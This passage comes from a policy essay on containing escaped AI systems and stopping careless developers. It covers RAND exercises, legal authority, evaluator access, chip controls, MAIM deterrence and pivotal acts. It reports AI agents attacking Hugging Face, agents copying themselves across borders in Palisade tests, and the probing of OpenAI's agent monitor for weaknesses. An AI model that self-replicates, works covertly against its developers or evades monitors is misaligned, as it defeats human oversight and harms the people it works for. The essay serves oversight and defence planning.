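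Attribution mattered most for what the players wanted to do about China. They considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to prevent it from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. But if an AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government would find it hard to mobilize against a country while asking it to open its data centers to investigators.

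The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

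They also didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or what else would stop working if it did. Many of the machines might come from foreign manufacturers whose help the government would need. Players in one session pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would use to organize a response. In two sessions, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since civilians might also destroy equipment the response depended on.

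Many players thought that by the second stage an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence about real systems, because the scenario had already given the AI control of machines worldwide and nobody tested whether the proposed measures would work. The exercise is better evidence about preparation, since experienced officials wanted plans, shutdown switches, backups and secure communications that they believed the government lacked.

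### Outlasting the system

If defenders can't remove a loose system quickly, they need to keep society working until they can. Two RAND papers from 2026 argue for this kind of resilience, although neither is mainly about an escaped AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is about a race between countries to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Frelinger and Mueller fear that a country may act rashly if it believes the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

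One proposal is for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, so that falling behind for a while would not be a disaster. It does not involve slowing AI down or winning the race. The idea is inspired by the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, since a country that can survive a first strike has less reason to strike first.

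The deterrent part of this strategy would work poorly against a loose system with nothing to lose. The resilience part would still help, because spare capacity and working backups limit the damage whether a rival country or a misaligned AI causes it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, proposes ways for individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and national governments to become more resilient to ordinary AI accidents, and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive one. If this is right, countries have a commercial reason to prepare even if they don't believe in a rogue AI.

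Defenders can outlast a loose system only if they delete its copies faster than it makes new ones. A hospital with paper records and a generator can manage for some days without its computers, but if the copies have multiplied by the time its fuel runs out, it will face a larger attacker.

### Who may act

Even a reliable hunting AI would need permission to enter other people's computers. The actions it could lawfully take would depend on who it worked for. The details vary between countries, but the table gives the general legal position when a loose system is running on a server abroad whose owner has not agreed to help.

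| The defending AI works for | What it may do at home | What it may do to the server abroad |
|---|---|---|
| A private security company | Protect its customers' computers | Nothing without consent, but it can warn the owner and the authorities |
| The police | Act against a system that has broken the law, with a warrant where the law requires one | Ask the other country's police to act |
| An army | Usually very little against its own citizens | Attack it within the laws of war, though the other country may treat this as an act of war |
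| A security service | Operate secretly within its legal powers | Enter the server secretly, probably in breach of local law and at the risk of a crisis if anyone finds out |
| A head of government, as an adviser with state powers | Whatever the constitution allows | Negotiate, or direct the army or security service to act |

The options with the widest reach are also the most dangerous if the defending AI is misaligned or somebody abuses it. A faulty security product can damage its customers' computers, while a faulty AI adviser with the powers of a state could start a war.

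What defenders can do also depends on the loose system's developer. A developer that wants help can consent to the deletion of its model, although defenders still need the owners of the computers to let them in. If the developer insists that the system is harmless, or wants it to gain power, defenders will usually need to show that the system has broken a law. That would be easy if the system had stolen money or broken into computers, but the police might have no grounds to act against one that rented its servers honestly and gained influence by persuading people.

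Governments could pass emergency laws that let defenders enter infected computers without waiting for each owner. These laws would have to define an emergency narrowly, since officials could use the same power to search computers for other reasons. The laws also wouldn't apply abroad. In one of Palisade's tests, an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and crossing a border was no harder for it than moving to a nearby machine. The Decoder reports that Palisade expects jurisdiction to be a severe problem for anyone trying to shut such an agent down.

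One country that refuses to help can undo the others' work. Suppose it hosts a tenth of the system's copies, and every other country deletes all the copies it hosts. If the remaining copies double every week and can spread abroad again, they will replace the deleted ones in a little over three weeks.

The law also gives defenders some advantages. They can ask a cloud provider to close an account, warn the public under their own names, and get help from the authorities. A loose system has to deceive people or break in to get similar help.

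### A channel between the United States and China

In every session of RAND's exercise, players wanted to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before a crisis, so that both sides would be familiar with the danger. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios.

A channel could help governments work out who was behind an attack. American officials might not believe a denial from the Chinese government, but it would be more convincing if it came with server records that the Americans could compare with their own. Either government could also use the channel to ask the other to shut down particular servers. That could be much faster than going through the courts, provided the government receiving the request had the power to do so.

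The channel could also prevent a drastic measure from causing a war. Vermeer thinks an electromagnetic pulse attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war unless countries had communicated and could credibly signal their intentions. Even a large internet shutdown might look like preparation for an attack. A warning through a channel both sides already trusted would reduce this danger but is unlikely to remove it.

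A channel between two governments doesn't cover copies running in other countries. It also works only if each government knows what its own companies are running, and a careless developer may not have told its government.

### Which loose systems defenders could stop today

Defenders have a good chance against a system that runs on known computers and whose developer wants to stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in this position because they ran on OpenAI's own machines.

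A highly capable system that had copied itself to rented computers would be harder to stop, but its size would make it easier to find. The largest models need many specialized chips, and only a limited number of data centers have enough of them. If cloud providers looked for unusual customers and the countries involved cooperated, they might find the copies within the first few weeks. Nobody has tried this against a system that was hiding, so the chance of success is very uncertain.

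A small model that spread through badly secured computers might be impossible to eradicate. Some computer worms still infect machines years after defenders learned how to remove them, and if the model was open-weight, anyone could release it again. But such a system would probably be much less capable than the defenders' AI. Defenders could tolerate a few surviving copies if they fixed the security flaws it exploited and protected the targets it could harm most.

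Today's methods offer little hope of stopping the system Vermeer describes, which is highly capable, has copies all over the world and needs no human maintainers. No known system is like this. Current AI depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people run, and a system that destroyed these would eventually destroy itself. That dependence will weaken if robots take over more of this work. Defenders also benefit from the large size of capable models, but this advantage may shrink because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from smaller models. A system as capable as today's best might eventually run on the ordinary computers that can run only small models now.

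## Stopping a careless developer before release

Defenders have little hope today of removing a highly capable system that has spread around the world, so their best chance may be to stop its developer before release. The ways to do this range from friendly advice to missile strikes. The more forceful methods depend less on the developer's cooperation, but they do more harm if the defenders are wrong about the project.

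| Means, from mildest to most forceful | Who has the authority | What aligned AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods and warnings | Anyone who has them | Cheaper methods and convincing demonstrations |
| Deals between developers | The companies, within antitrust law | Checks that everyone is keeping the deal |
| Outside evaluators | The company, unless a law requires them | Faster reading of logs and transcripts |
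| Tracking and denying computing power | Governments; cloud providers for their own customers | Searches of shipping records and satellite images |
| Sabotage | Nobody under the target country's law, though states do it | Cyberattacks, or inspections that make attacks unnecessary |
| Military threat | Governments, within international law | Better intelligence about the target |

### Advice, warnings and deals

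Anthropic hopes to spread good practices through what it calls a "race to the top". Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. The method also has little effect on a company that doesn't compete for the same recruits.

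A frightening incident may be more persuasive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the fact that AI had begun to help build its own successors. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

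Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development.

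Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support. If the careless developer stays out of the deal, careful companies that work at three-quarters speed for a year also lose three months of their lead. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and guarding against model theft, but neither measure slows a careless developer at home.

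### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step has made the most progress. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space, and internal tools comparable to those used by its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

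METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House accord in which they agree to independent evaluations.

OpenAI's program is narrower. The company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. For example, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

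Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programs and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the program in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

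Outsiders can find weaknesses that a company has missed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Aligned AI could read far more transcripts than a few people can. But if the evaluators use the company's own model for this, it may miss the same problems as the system it is checking.

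The main limitation is that evaluators can't stop a release, and a careless developer doesn't have to let them in. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see. A company can also choose a friendly evaluator. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Still, if all the careful developers admit credible evaluators, governments will at least know to look at any developer that refuses.

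Only a law can bind a developer that refuses to stop. In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The same month, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit over past incidents may make a company more careful, but it is a slow way to stop a particular release.

### Tracking and denying computing power

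A careless developer can't train a dangerous system without enough chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium.

The proposal would require anyone selling such chips to have a license that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, and satellites would look for undeclared data centers. A chip could also calculate its location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. This method is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to identify the country, so a smuggled chip could switch itself off.

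These controls target terrorists and other rogue actors, but a careless company may be able to buy its chips legally. To stop such a company, a government would also need the power to suspend a license on safety grounds. Cloud providers could help without a new law, and Karnofsky has suggested they might favor developers endorsed by a respected international agency. Denying computing power will become less effective as developers find ways to train equally capable systems with fewer chips.

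### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Export controls can't stop a state that already has enough chips or makes its own. For this case, Hendrycks and colleagues describe *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which states deter one another's reckless projects by threatening to sabotage them. They argue as follows:

1. A state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it stays in control. If it loses control, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others.
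2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds.
3. They are able to do so, because large AI projects are hard to protect. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies could still get in.
4. If every state understands this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

The threats form an escalation ladder, on which states would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. If that failed, they could openly attack data centers or power plants, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this order clear in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centers far from cities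 and agreeing not to fortify them.

Rivals must be able to tell a dangerous project from a data center running ordinary chatbots. The main warning sign is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

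Spies might discover a recursion, and a state could also demand inspections under threat of sabotage. Aligned AI could inspect a project's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, so no human inspector would learn the developer's secrets. But both countries would have to trust the AI inspector.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could restrain a careless company through its own government, which would have a reason to stop the company before a foreign state attacked it. This could work even if the company didn't believe misalignment was a risk. But the same threat applies to careful developers, because rivals fear a superintelligence whether or not its owner controls it. Careful developers could therefore lose the lead they need for containment.

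Covert sabotage also conflicts with good security, because measures that stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights make sabotage harder too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and would be dangerously unstable.

### Red lines, delays and escalation

A country can usually tell when somebody has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, counts this clear red line among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. AI research, by contrast, becomes automated gradually. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that a state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. It also finds the plan circular, because rivals need inspections to know whether a project has crossed the line, but they get inspections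 only by threatening to attack a project that has crossed it.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to several critics, argues that an intelligence recursion is a useful red line. One of the critics, David Abecassis, had argued that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence. They also say that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and rivals seem reluctant to test it.

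This is a reasonable answer for a government that knows what it is doing and wants to avoid retaliation, but it is less convincing for a careless developer. MIRI notes that developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, so a careless developer might cross a vague line without realizing it.

Another disagreement is about whether the threat would deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a first strike disarms the enemy with probability π and otherwise leads to destruction D, and the attempt costs I. The attacker gains only if the prize is worth more than

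(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If π is 10 percent and I is negligible, the prize has to be worth nine times the destruction. A state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so it has good reason to wait. In the AI race, however, a state that waits may still lose everything, because the leader could dominate it or cause a disaster that kills everyone. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives it much less reason to hold back.

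Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, since rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Rivals must then be able to carry out the threat, and MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either.

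If sabotage stops a project with probability p, success is worth V, and the attempt costs K, a state still gains by trying if

(1 − p) × V > K

If success is worth ten times the cost of the project, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues add that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well try to build the AI. MIRI thinks rivals would then have to threaten something beyond the AI project itself, which would increase the risk of war.

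Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined state would have to spend resources protecting its project, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refused all inspections and negotiations, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions.

Critics also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that clear communication and inspections would reduce it. They are right that states would fear one another's projects even without MAIM. But if governments come to regard sabotage as legitimate self-defense, it will be easier for one of them to act on a mistaken fear.

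MIRI would prefer earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in one place. A foreign state can see a chip factory much more easily than an automated research program. But everyone would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI, and careful developers would have to stop too.

### Military threats and last resorts

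In 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on advanced AI. MIRI quotes his view that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and international law generally allows force only in self-defense or with the approval of the UN Security Council. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, but that argument is harder to apply to a careless company that only wants to sell a product.

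Karnofsky also accepts military threats as a last resort. If the monitoring agency in his Magma scenario concluded that milder measures couldn't stop dangerous deployments, it might recommend that governments suppress AI development worldwide by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military action. Legislatures could authorize some of this in advance, but he expects the agency's influence to come mainly from its reputation for expertise.

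He thinks the people making this request should already have good relationships with the governments. Otherwise, a government that hears how powerful and dangerous AI is might decide to deploy its own systems before its rivals do.

### Pivotal acts

All of these measures require many people to cooperate or give in to threats. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* describes an alternative that requires neither, called a *pivotal act*. This is a single action, carried out with the help of an aligned system, that prevents anyone else from building a system that would destroy the world. His example is an AI that builds tiny machines to burn every GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it only to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be.

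Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that planning a pivotal act causes conflict. If a company intends to shut down every other AI project by force, governments and competitors have good reason to treat it as an enemy. They may race to finish first or attack the company before it is ready. The company's own employees may also distrust one another, since whoever directs the system will have enormous power. Critch would rather developers use AI to demonstrate its dangers so that existing institutions can regulate it.

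Yudkowsky replies to such proposals that weaker measures fail. He thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one a year later. He also doesn't expect governments to act on warnings, given their record after Covid-19. But an AI strong enough for a pivotal act would be catastrophic if it were misaligned, so the plan requires developers to meet a very high standard of alignment when they have had the least practice.

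However, weaker measures can help without solving the problem permanently. If inspections and chip controls delay the careless developer by a year, and defenders use that year well, the developer's system may no longer be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest if careless developers' capabilities keep growing faster than everyone else's defenses.

The researcher Seth Herd argues that solving alignment may not be enough if nobody prevents others from building powerful AI. He expects the first very capable systems to follow the orders of whoever controls them. If progress is fairly slow, no system will be able to stop all the others easily, and the people controlling these systems may not dare to try. More and more people will then control systems that can improve themselves. Eventually, one of these people may tell a system to hide, grow stronger and seize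 power. Herd thinks whoever attacks first will probably win, so even people who would prefer peace have a reason to attack.

One commenter argued that this was contradictory. If the first attack wins, a careful developer could perform a pivotal act fairly easily, and if a pivotal act is too difficult, a malicious owner couldn't stop new rivals from appearing either. Herd replied that an act can be both possible and very difficult, and that careful people might put it off because it would be bloody. A ruthless attacker does have an easier task, because it can use plans that a careful developer would reject because of the casualties.

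Herd thinks the world could survive for some time with a handful of government-controlled superintelligences, much as it has survived with nine nuclear-armed states. He hopes that the first governments to have such systems will work together to stop others from building them and will share the benefits. That would still be a pivotal act, but a group of governments would have a better claim to the authority to do it than a single company would.

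### When prevention is worth its cost

Suppose a project has a probability q of releasing a dangerous system, and reactive containment would stop that system with probability c. If it fails, the loss is L. Without prevention, the expected loss is q × (1 − c) × L. If prevention works with probability s, it removes that share of the loss, so it is worth attempting if

cost of prevention < q × s × (1 − c) × L

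With q at 10 percent, s at 50 percent and c at 90 percent, prevention is worth up to 0.5 percent of the loss. The table gives this limit for other values of q and c, with s still at 50 percent.

| Chance of a dangerous release (q) | Reaction works 50% of the time | Reaction works 90% of the time | Reaction works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% of L | 0.05% of L | 0.005% of L |
| 10% | 2.5% of L | 0.5% of L | 0.05% of L |
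| 50% | 12.5% of L | 2.5% of L | 0.25% of L |

If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, 0.5 percent of L is $50 billion, which would pay for many inspections. But it wouldn't justify a missile strike with a 2 percent chance of starting a war as bad as the catastrophe, because the expected loss from that war is 2 percent of L. If reacting after a release would work only half the time, prevention is worth up to 2.5 percent of L, and the strike might just be justified. The case for force therefore depends heavily on how well defenders could cope after a release.

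If defenders use a delay to raise c from 90 to 95 percent, they halve the expected loss, the same reduction they would get from a 50 percent chance of preventing the release. MIRI's objection that sabotage only delays a project is therefore a stronger argument against MAIM as a deterrent than against using sabotage to gain time.

Threats can also make a dangerous release more likely. A developer that fears an attack may hurry, skip tests or move its work somewhere secret. If a threat raises the chance of a dangerous release from 10 to 20 percent, and prevention succeeds half the time, the risk only falls back to 10 percent.

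### Stopping the wrong project

Defenders have to estimate q from the outside, so they will sometimes target a harmless project. Suppose 10 of 100 projects would release a dangerous system, and an assessment flags 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag eight dangerous projects and nine harmless ones. This is accurate enough for deciding which companies to inspect, but if governments destroyed every flagged project, more than half of their targets would be harmless.

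The problem gets worse if any one of several governments can act alone. If each of ten governments has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will want to attack it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone uses force would reduce such mistakes, but it would also make it easier for a country to protect its own careless developer.

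A government that can close dangerous AI projects could deliberately misjudge which ones are dangerous, to help favored companies or keep a rival country poor. The leading companies would also benefit if regulators judged their competitors careless. Published criteria, a right of appeal and short time limits on emergency orders would make abuse harder, though appeals take time that defenders may not have. These checks would not work against a company that had already carried out a pivotal act.

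In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that detection is more important than prevention, by which he means training a model to refuse dangerous requests. He cites a colleague's remark that alarms, not locks, keep burglars out of houses. Someone serious about building a weapon will look for help elsewhere after a refusal, and many questions about biology come mostly from people with good reasons to ask. Detection lets the developer investigate suspicious users without turning everyone else away.

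Some of this also applies to careless developers. If governments monitor all large projects, they can leave the harmless ones alone and have better evidence against the rest. After release, a system may copy itself to places the defenders can't reach before anyone responds, so Barak's argument supports monitoring projects before release more than waiting to detect the system afterwards. As he acknowledges, monitoring also threatens privacy, because a government that can watch every large AI project can learn a great deal about the people who use them.
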